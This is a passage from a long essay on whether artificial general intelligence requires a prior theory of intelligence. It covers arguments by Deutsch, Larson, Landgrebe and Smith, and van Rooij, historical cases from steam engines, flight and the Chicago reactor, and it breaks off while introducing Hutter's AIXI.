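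Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who edited Wang's 2012 book with him, answered Deutsch that same year. He agreed that AGI was possible, but he thought it was held up by weak computers, scarce funding and the difficulty of getting many specialized components to work together, not by a lack of philosophy. Computing power and funding have since grown enormously and AI systems have become far more general, which fits Goertzel's first two reasons better than Deutsch's diagnosis. His third reason has held up less well, because language models got most of their range of abilities from one kind of network trained to predict text rather than from specialized components.

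### Their views in 2025 and 2026

Some of what Larson wrote about deep learning in 2021 has turned out to be wrong. He held that inductive systems do well only in narrow settings with plenty of data, but a single language model can now write software, discuss law and solve olympiad mathematics. He also wrote that the industry's strategy was "guaranteed to lead to disillusionment" without radically new concepts, but companies have kept spending more on larger versions of the same approach, as he complains in his newer essay. Whether deep learning is a dead end on the way to AGI depends on the definition of AGI. Larson was wrong about this too by the standard Greg Brockman used when he said that OpenAI had reached AGI.

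There is better evidence for his view that machines are bad at abduction. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, describes Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark from the companies Elorian and Scale AI. Its 522 questions are about what an image or video clip implies without showing, such as what happened before the scene or what the people in it intend. People scored 93.1% on a single try, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%.

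This large gap does not show that there is no bridge. Two weaker models scored about 26%, so Astra could not have got more than half of the questions right by blind guessing. Many of the errors also seem to have been errors of perception. In 20% of the failures a model misidentified an object, a person or someone's role, and in another 21% it missed a detail that decided the answer. Larson could fairly say that knowing which detail matters is part of abduction. Clark is more impressed by how well the models did, since many people had assumed that such tasks would require a different kind of AI.

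Larson has kept his main view. In the newer essay, apparently from 2026, he writes that there is still no settled theory of intelligence and that making models larger has proved inadequate. He says a small team with a new theory of learning cannot compete for attention with trillion-parameter systems. He dismisses rising scores on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, because researchers optimize their systems for the test without giving them common sense. But he also says nobody knows whether current methods are converging on the abilities that matter, simulating some of them, or bypassing them with statistical shortcuts. This claim is easier to defend than his statement that deep learning is a dead end, and hard to reconcile with it.

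The same essay contains a good example against the necessity claim. Support vector machines, an older method of machine learning, come with a mathematical guarantee that if training settles on a solution, it is the best one available to that method. Neural networks have no such guarantee and might settle on a poor solution. Researchers still switched to neural networks because they performed better once there was enough data and computing power. Larson regards this as a retreat from science, and it may have been one, but researchers got further with the method they understood less.

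In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast interview, Deutsch said that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast and were going in a great direction, though "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. He called AGI the one kind of program that "we don't understand even in principle" and said he saw no sign that this was changing. When the interviewer asked what a sign would be, Deutsch said it would be in a published book or paper, not in a machine. The publication would explain what general intelligence is, and why any program with that property would have it.

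Deutsch accepted a different kind of evidence in a conversation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on September 24, 2025 (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*). Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum physics, and could explain how it had done so and why it had decided to work on the problem. Deutsch agreed that this would show general intelligence, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*.

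For Deutsch, why a model works on a physics problem matters as much as whether it solves it. He says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and a machine that turns prompts into output does not choose its motivations. On this view, a model that solved quantum gravity only because a physicist told it to would probably not qualify as generally intelligent.

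Deutsch's two answers are hard to reconcile. If a language model passed Altman's test before anyone had published a theory of general intelligence, the machine would have come before the discovery. He may be confident that this will never happen, but by accepting the test he has allowed that he could turn out to be wrong.

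## Two attempted proofs that intelligence cannot be engineered this way

Deutsch and Larson think AGI has to wait for a discovery, but others have tried to prove something stronger. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that mathematics cannot adequately model the mind and so nobody will ever build an AGI. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a theorem that no method can learn human-like behaviour from examples in a realistic amount of time.

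### Landgrebe and Smith: no model, no machine

Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Computers run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. To build a machine as intelligent as a person, engineers would have to reproduce the behaviour of the human mind, and for that they need an adequate model of it.
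3. The mind is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
4. Nobody can adequately model a complex system.

The second premise is a mathematical version of the necessity claim, and the fourth is that we will never have the theory the second requires. "Complex" is a technical term here for systems that evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and have no fixed set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems.

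Their case for the fourth premise depends mainly on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one die a thousand times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling a thousand dice once.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much as before, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while the expected wealth is about $13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts.

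Machine learning needs a similar stability. A network's score on its training examples indicates its later performance only if later situations come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing new kinds of situations, so a network can pass every test and still fail afterwards.

This is a real problem for engineers, but it does not make the task impossible. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a one-line model describes it completely, and anyone who recorded the multipliers for a few hundred rounds could work out the rule. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, which they say nobody can treat as a set of recurring patterns. If so, the problem is a lack of patterns rather than non-ergodicity, and human behaviour has plenty of patterns, such as grammar. Their point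 about new situations shows only that good training scores do not guarantee success, and people have no such guarantee in new situations either.

### Rapaport's reply

A year after the book came out, William Rapaport, a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, answered it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that nobody now knows how to model a complex system, or that no such model could ever exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first.

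They compare their result to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He showed that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. The book cites the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a future revolution in mathematics. Rapaport suggests that physicists could have made the same argument about their own subject before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus.

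Rapaport's other objection, to the second premise, is stronger. Even if nobody can model the brain perfectly, an AGI may not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers are not that reliable, and that a sensible standard would be fewer serious accidents than people cause. He also distinguishes emulating a mind, which means going through the same steps, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. Human abilities vary a great deal, and an AGI would only have to fall within their range.

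Rapaport adds that a usable model has to leave things out, because an agent that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He cites Wang's definition of intelligence, which includes coping with insufficient knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, had themselves compared a computer's best possible performance to a weather forecast, which only partly imitates the real weather. But forecasts are useful enough that people plan harvests and flights around them.

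In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith respond to Deutsch's claim that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. They call this a conjecture about physics and say it would not hurt their case, because a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. They do not claim that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. So they use "impossible" to mean "unobtainable in practice", which is close to the first of Rapaport's two meanings.

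They also define intelligence as the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation, and say that human brains have it. Yet they are strict materialists, so they must accept that a physical object does this without anyone giving it an adequate model of the world. They answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run mathematical models.

The word "model" has two meanings here. It can mean a description that a scientist understands and could write down, which is roughly a theory. It can also mean any function that a program computes, as when Landgrebe and Smith call language models "huge implicit models". In the first sense, their opening premise is false, because engineers run trained networks that nobody understands. In the second sense, the premise is true, but then an AGI needs a model only in the way that every program does, and experiments would have to determine whether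 training could find a good enough one.

The book made at least one experimentally testable claim. According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith said that nobody could even begin to collect the data to train a network that responds appropriately to a conversation as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following July Rapaport thought it arguably responded this way, although he agreed with Landgrebe and Smith that it did not understand what it was saying.

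Their argument gives good reason to think that nobody will soon write down an exact predictive model of a human brain, but it does not show that an AGI needs one. Rapaport notes that, by their own account, steam engines and computers are also complex systems, and engineers build both.

### The Ingenia theorem

Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, she and her colleagues assume that human thought is a form of computation, so some program could behave as people do. They ask how hard it would be to find that program by learning from examples.

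They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that does slightly better than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

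Here *s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *A*(*s*) is the program's response, *B* is the set of all possible responses, and *B*ₛ is the set of responses that people might give. If there are 16 possible responses and people might give any of 4, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The required margin over guessing, *ε*(*n*), can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*. With a margin of 1/*n*² and situations of 100 bits, Dr. Ingenia's program would have to be right 25.01% of the time. She needs only a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

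According to the theorem, this problem is intractable. A method is tractable if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, *n*² steps is 10,000, which a computer finishes at once. But 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

The proof relies on NP-hardness, a standard kind of evidence that a problem is intractable. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A completed sudoku, for example, is quick to check even if it took hours to solve. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

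Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, 0 or 1, along with a promise that either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that this problem is intractable, based on a hardness result Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

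Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could use it on the puzzle as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, and run the learning method on them several times.
2. Test each resulting program on fresh examples.
3. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, the method is assumed to find one that beats chance. If none exists, no short program can beat chance, so the method cannot produce one that does. Either way, her answer is very probably right. That would give her a fast solution to a puzzle that has no fast solution, so her fast learning method cannot exist.

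Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human only until someone tests it rigorously. They say that existing systems miss even the low bar in the theorem. That is hard to believe of language models, which predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. They could reply that writing is only a part of behaviour, and that the theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at one level of complexity does not refute it.

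The standard also measures how closely a machine imitates people, so an answer better than any person would give would count as wrong. Even a flawless version of the theorem would leave open whether engineers could build a machine that is as capable as people without behaving like them.

### Hard in the worst case, easy on the cases that occur

An NP-hard problem can have many easy cases. Suppose a host is choosing whom to invite from 30 people, and friends send demands. Each demand is a list of up to three wishes, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carla", and the host satisfies it by granting any one of them. The host has 2³⁰ possible guest lists, more than a billion. For *n* people, deciding whether any list satisfies every demand is NP-hard.

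But suppose that nobody ever sends more than two wishes:

- Invite Ann, or invite Bob.
- Leave out Bob, or invite Carla.
- Leave out Carla, or leave out Dev.

The host tries leaving Ann out. The first demand then means inviting Bob, the second means inviting Carla, and the third means leaving Dev out. Everyone is satisfied. If this chain had ended in a contradiction, the host would have tried inviting Ann instead, and if that had failed too, no list would work. Once a choice leads to no contradiction, the host never has to revisit it, so 30 people take at most 60 tries. With three wishes in each demand, leaving Ann out would still leave a choice between the other two, and the choices would multiply.

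A proof that the three-wish problem is NP-hard would give this host reason to worry only if someone also showed that the demands people actually send are hard.

### What the theorem assumes about people

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, says the Ingenia proof leaves this out. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that *D* changes meaning, from the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem to any distribution from which a fast program could draw examples in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method might work well on human behaviour but fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues say has no special connection to human cognition. In that case, there would be no contradiction.

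Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, though neural networks were already doing this well in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

The switch also affects van Rooij and colleagues' claim that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's because their idealized conditions make hers easier. Perfect data do make her task easier, but requiring her method to work on every distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown that her task is easier overall.

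Guerzhoy reports a defence, found in the paper and in van Rooij's comments, that the proof allows only distributions that a fast process could generate, as human thought presumably does. He replies that this still allows far too much. A fast program can compute a cryptographic hash, which scrambles a message so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything like that. People can follow such a procedure with pen and paper, but then their written steps could be part of the data, which may make the learning problem much easier. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes a more general obstacle that researchers have long recognized, which is that the standard hardness assumptions are about worst cases, while learning is about average cases.

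Van Rooij and Guest have since emphasized explanation more. An article from Radboud University compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. The comparison is a good reason not to mistake a working model for a theory of the mind. But it does not repair the proof, and sailors used those tables successfully without a theory.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an objection from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced people, and producing beings with human-level language is intractable unless NP problems have fast solutions, then either those fast solutions exist or people are the result of almost unbelievable luck. This counts against the claim that making a mind is intractable in itself. The objection applies less to Dr. Ingenia, who has to learn from examples and does not have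 billions of years.

The theorem cannot be about human behaviour alone, for a simpler reason. A problem is intractable only if no fast method for solving it exists, known or unknown. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program behaves as people do. A method that ignored the data and printed that program would be fast and would succeed. Such a method exists, even though nobody knows how to write it. The intractability must therefore come from requiring one method to work for many different distributions.

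The proof does show that, on the usual assumptions about NP, no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions can't be learned quickly. A successful learner therefore needs an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some patterns over others) that suits the world it has to learn about. The first networks to do well on ImageNet had such a bias, because their layout suited natural images.

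Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that a suitable bias for AGI does not exist or will never be found. Engineers might learn which bias to build in from a theory of intelligence. They might also find it by trying many designs and keeping the ones that work, which the theorem does not rule out.

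## Steam engines, aeroplanes and the nuclear reactor: which came first, the theory or the machine

People who think artificial general intelligence can be built without a theory of intelligence usually cite the steam engine and the aeroplane, which seem to have come before the theories that explain them. Those who think a theory is necessary can cite the nuclear reactor, whose behaviour physicists calculated before they built it. Kevin Kelly (2026) argues in *Without a theory of intelligence* that even steam engineers lost decades because they lacked a theory of heat.

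### Steam: a century of engines before the theory

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The engine wasted most of its heat because the cold water chilled the cylinder on every stroke and fresh steam had to warm it again. In 1769 James Watt patented a remedy, which condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

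Neither man had a theory of how heat produces motion, but they did have some science to work with. Experimenters in the 1600s had shown that air has weight and pushes into a vacuum, and Watt carefully measured how much steam a model of Newcomen's engine used.

By 1824 steam engines were draining mines, driving ships and spinning cloth. That year the French engineer Sadi Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, complained that "the attempts to improve them are still directed almost by chance". Nobody knew whether engines could go on improving forever, or whether air or alcohol vapour might work better than steam.

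Carnot began by observing that heat drives an engine only as it passes from hot to cold, much as water drives a mill only by falling. An ideal engine could also run backwards, using up work to carry heat from cold to hot. Suppose another engine got more work than the ideal one from the same heat and the same two temperatures. Part of its work could drive the ideal engine backwards and return the heat to the furnace, and the pair could keep producing the rest indefinitely without fuel. Carnot considered this impossible. So no engine can do better than the ideal one, and the limit depends on the two temperatures, not on the fluid.

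He did not know how to calculate the limit from the temperatures. Later physicists worked it out:

maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

The temperatures are in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. Steam at 180 °C, which needs a high-pressure boiler, raises the limit to 1 − 313/453, or 31%.

An engineer could find out by tinkering that one engine burned less coal than another, but not how far either was from the best possible engine, or that switching from steam to alcohol would not change the limit. Carnot's theory also showed that engines wasted heat wherever it flowed straight from a hot body to a colder one without moving anything. Carnot noticed that this happened whenever cold water entered a hot boiler, and suggested warming the water first by using it to cool a small extra engine. Power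 stations now preheat their boiler water with partly used steam. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

The theory did all this despite serious faults. Carnot assumed that heat is a substance that passes through an engine undiminished, when in fact the engine turns some of it into work. No real engine can follow his ideal cycle. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, calls the idea behind the cycle internally contradictory, since everything has to be in perfect balance and still move. The ideal cycle was useful anyway, because engineers could calculate how far a real engine fell short of it.

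Carnot printed 600 copies at his own expense, and the book was little read until the engineer Émile Clapeyron drew attention to it in 1834, according to a passage quoted at Asimov Press. Around 1850 William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and Rudolf Clausius corrected the mistake about heat and kept the limit. Carnot fits the weak form of the single-theorist claim well, because he had the decisive idea alone but other people had to correct it.

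Steam engines are one of the clearest historical counterexamples to the claim that a machine requires a theory first, because they worked for 112 years before anyone published the theory behind them. Kelly's complaint is about how good the engines were, so it doesn't contradict this.

### Flight: an equation without an explanation

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, when physicists still had no complete theory of why wings lift. The theory that eventually succeeded treats the air passing a wing as a straight flow with a circular motion added. The circular motion makes the air move faster over the top of the wing than underneath, and the pressure is lower where the air is faster. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed this in the 1890s, but Britain's university-trained theorists looked down on him because he had gone to a technical school, according to Flying. He published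 a book on it in 1907. Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Zhukovsky in Russia worked out the mathematics separately between 1902 and 1906, and Ludwig Prandtl's group in Göttingen extended it to wings of realistic shape during the First World War.

The Wrights used none of this, but they did have an equation, which NASA gives as:

*L* = *k* × *V*² × *A* × *c*

*L* is the lift in pounds, *V* the speed through the air in miles per hour and *A* the wing area in square feet. Smeaton's coefficient, *k*, is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that meets the air head-on at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, *c*, is the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area, and depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind.

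The accepted value of Smeaton's coefficient, *k*, was 0.005. Others had derived it from John Smeaton's 1759 paper on windmills and watermills, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Smeaton's Coefficient*. The Wright brothers used this value and lift coefficients published by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal to design a glider in 1901. They expected the glider to lift itself and a pilot, 250 pounds in all, in a 15-mile-per-hour wind, but it could barely lift its own 100 pounds, even at a much steeper angle than they had planned.

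The brothers corrected *k* before the wind tunnel tests that produced their tables, though people often credit the tunnel with the correction. Wilbur explained in a letter of October 1901 (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*) that he had traced an error in their kite and glider calculations to the old coefficient. The physicist Samuel Langley and the US Weather Bureau had measured values about a third lower, so he adopted 0.0033. The modern value is 0.00326.

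The 1903 Flyer shows how much the correction mattered. It had 510 square feet of wing and weighed 750 pounds with its pilot, according to the Museum of Flight's *Wright 1903 Flyer replica*. On the first flight its speed through the air was about 45 feet per second, or 30.7 miles per hour. If the lift equalled the weight, *c* must have been about 0.473. The two coefficients then give:

- corrected: 0.0033 × 30.7² × 510 × 0.473 ≈ 750 pounds
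- old: 0.005 × 30.7² × 510 × 0.473 ≈ 1,136 pounds

The first line has to come out right because *c* comes from the flight itself. The second shows that a designer who trusted the old coefficient would have expected 337 square feet of wing to lift 750 pounds. At that speed, wings of that size would have lifted about 495 pounds, less than the Flyer's empty weight of 605 pounds.

Correcting *k* explained only part of the 1901 glider's missing lift. NASA says the glider had produced a third of the lift predicted. The corrected *k* lowered the prediction by a third, so the glider was still producing half the predicted lift. The remaining error was in *c*. Lilienthal had measured short wings with an elliptical outline, and the Wrights' wings were long, thin rectangles.

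So the Wright brothers took their own measurements. They first mounted a small curved surface and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel and rode with it through calm air. According to Lilienthal's table, the two should have balanced with the curved surface at 5° to the wind, but they balanced at 18°. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, made 100 to 200 small models, and tested the most promising ones by changing one feature at a time. They used the results to design their 1902 glider, which made nearly a thousand glides.

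Wright and Wright (1908), in *The Wright Brothers Aeroplane*, recalled that they had begun with "absolute faith in the existing scientific data" and ended up relying on their own. They still thought reading earlier work had been worthwhile, because it steered them away from hopeless designs. By 1903 they had measured regularities but no deep theory. They could calculate how large a wing had to be, but could not explain why a curved wing lifts more than a flat one. The scaling laws of language models are regularities of this kind.

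### The reactor: a calculation before the machine

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard first hypothesized a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, according to the American Physical Society. If a neutron could break up an atomic nucleus and release two or more neutrons, those could break up more nuclei, and the process would multiply. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, thought this was impossible, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*.

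Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and discovered by accident that its nuclei were splitting. So theory did not come first at every step, but once physicists knew about fission, they could work out what a reactor would need before anyone built one.

The main quantity was the multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. A larger pile of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so there is a critical size at which the factor reaches 1. The physicist Arthur Compton remembered Enrico Fermi going to a blackboard and simply deriving the equation for the critical size, as quoted in Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*.

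Someone who stacked uranium and graphite without this theory would probably have given up. A pile does not run at all below its critical size, even at 90% of it, so an experimenter would not know whether he had the wrong materials or too little of them. Even slightly impure graphite absorbs enough neutrons to prevent the reaction. An experimenter who did succeed might have started a reaction he could not control, which would have endangered people nearby if he had worked where Fermi did, in a squash court in the middle of Chicago.

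In *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, he wrote that his team first built and tested about thirty piles that were too small to run. From these they estimated the multiplication factor of each combination of materials. Then they built the full pile in layers. Each night they left indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. If the materials had been only just good enough to sustain a chain reaction in a pile of infinite size, the foil's activity, *A*, would have grown in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, *R*, and *R*²/*A* would have stayed constant. With better materials, *R*²/*A* falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), which was secret until 1951, gives the measurements, some of which are below.

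| Layers built | Foil activity *A* (counts per minute) | *R*²/*A* (*R* in cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

Between layers 51 and 54 the last column fell by 15.5, or about 5.2 a layer. At that rate the remaining 9.5 would reach zero after another 1.8 layers, so the pile would become critical just before layer 56. The team stopped building at layer 57. On December 2, 1942, they pulled out the last strip of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and the reaction began to double about once a minute, with a multiplication factor of 1.0006. A small share of the neutrons emerge some time after fission, and this delay kept the growth slow enough to control by hand. The team let the pile reach half a watt, then shut it down.

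The earlier calculations had overestimated the pile's critical size. According to the US government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Builders who trusted those estimates and skipped the nightly measurements could have passed the critical size without knowing it.

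Fermi's theory was also shallower than "theory first" suggests. It described how a population of neutrons grows and shrinks, but nobody could calculate from basic physics how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. The team relied on measurements for that, as the Wrights had for lift. Fermi did not work alone either, and he wrote in his report that such an experiment needs a large number of physicists.

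### Rahimi, LeCun and "alchemy"

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley won a test-of-time award for a paper at NIPS, machine learning's main conference. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had "become alchemy" (Synced (2017)). He meant that researchers relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody properly understood.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that "engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. He argued that this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it becomes useful. He compared complaining about the lack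 of theory to criticizing Watt for not being Carnot.

"Almost always" is too strong. The reactor is an exception, and so are two of his own examples, radio and the computer, considering the theory that mattered to their inventors. James Clerk Maxwell's equations had implied that radio waves exist some twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any, although radio did come before information theory. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

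LeCun's better argument was that researchers in his own field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite plenty of evidence that they worked, in favour of methods with theoretical guarantees. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Larson sees the return to neural networks as a retreat, but LeCun thought leaving them was the mistake, and the results since 2017 favour LeCun.

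But Rahimi and Recht had not asked for theory to come first. In a follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, and that they did not want the field to slow down. They objected to the habit of trying things until a benchmark score goes up. They said that batch normalization, a standard step that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers, worked amazingly well for reasons nobody understood. They also pointed out that researchers adjust their networks until the usual training method works on them, so a method that reduces training error faster can produce a network that does worse on new data.

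They wanted something close to what the Wrights did in the autumn of 1901. The brothers had no theory of lift, but they stopped adjusting gliders and ran controlled experiments until they knew which number in their calculations was wrong. LeCun could cite them as an example of building before the theory was complete, though their experiments could also support Rahimi's objection to guessing.

### What decides the order

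The Wright brothers' propellers are the best evidence on whether the theory or the machine came first. Ships had used screw propellers for decades, and the brothers assumed that they could borrow the theory from marine engineers. But shipbuilders could pay for many trials and had built propellers without a theory, so the engineers had only rules of thumb from long experience. Orville wrote in *How We Made The First Flight* that he and Wilbur had neither the time nor the money to find a good propeller by trial, so they decided to rely more on theory. They treated each blade as a wing travelling in a spiral and argued for months about how its speed, its angle and the moving air affected one another. Their first propellers, built entirely from calculation, turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed.

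Trial and error also needs failures that people can see and survive. A glider that will not lift is an obvious failure, and the Wright brothers could fly theirs as a kite with nobody on board. Gliding was still dangerous, and Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. Failures in codes are harder to see, because a spy who has broken one keeps quiet about it. This is probably one reason why centuries of clever codes turned out to be weak. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a computer scientist's blog post on the exchange, likens cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy.

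The third condition is that a poor version must be worth something. Newcomen's engine was very inefficient, but it pumped water, so mine owners paid for it and engineers had something to improve. Carnot likened the first steam apparatus to a raft and the engines of his day to a modern ship. An undersized reactor is useless to a customer, and it was very valuable to Fermi only because his theory let him recognize the rising count on a piece of foil as progress.

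### Where the analogy with intelligence is weak

AI meets the first condition better than one might expect from the cost of training a large model, because training consists of an enormous number of tiny automatic trials. Researchers can also try out ideas on small models first, as the Wrights did with strips of steel in a wind tunnel.

The other two conditions are less certain. A mine owner could measure an engine by the water it raised, and anyone could see whether the Flyer was off the ground. Researchers do not agree on how to measure intelligence, so a machine might pass the available tests and still lack something essential. If Deutsch is right that thinking is all or nothing, AGI is more like the reactor than the aeroplane, and rising test scores may be poor evidence of how close anyone is to building it. But the reactor's builders could measure their approach to a sharp threshold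 long before they crossed it, which is a reason to be less confident than Deutsch is.

The three machines are also a biased sample, because all of them worked. A fairer sample would include failures such as alchemy. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn cheap metals into gold. They could afford their experiments and easily tell when one had failed, and they discovered useful chemistry along the way. But they could never have succeeded, because no chemical reaction changes one element into another. In 1941 physicists turned mercury into gold by bombarding it with neutrons, which nobody would have thought of doing without a theory of the nucleus.

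Someone who doubts that a theory is necessary can answer that the alchemists never produced any gold, while language models already do much of what people use intelligence for. Deutsch would presumably say that this is only imitation. Alchemists also made imitations, in the form of gold-coloured alloys, but goldsmiths could reliably test for real gold.

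## AIXI: one theorist's mathematical theory of intelligence

AIXI, the ideal agent that Wang faulted because no computer can run it, would act as intelligently as possible in surroundings it knows nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published the theory in 2000, long before any machine had general abilities. It is the clearest example of a general theory of intelligence that is largely one person's work. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* lists Hutter as its only author and gives a street address in Munich instead of a university.

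### Solomonoff's rule for prediction

At each step in Hutter's theory, an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the observation is the position on the board, and the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked could find the best action with a method that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. It would find the best last action of its life for every possible situation, then the best second-to-last action, and so on back to the present. In a new environment, the agent has to infer how the environment works from what has happened so far.

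Hutter took his method of inference from Ray Solomonoff, who had published it in 1964. Solomonoff treated every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from:

1. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is its length in bits.
3. For each thing that could come next, add up the weights of the programs that predict it.

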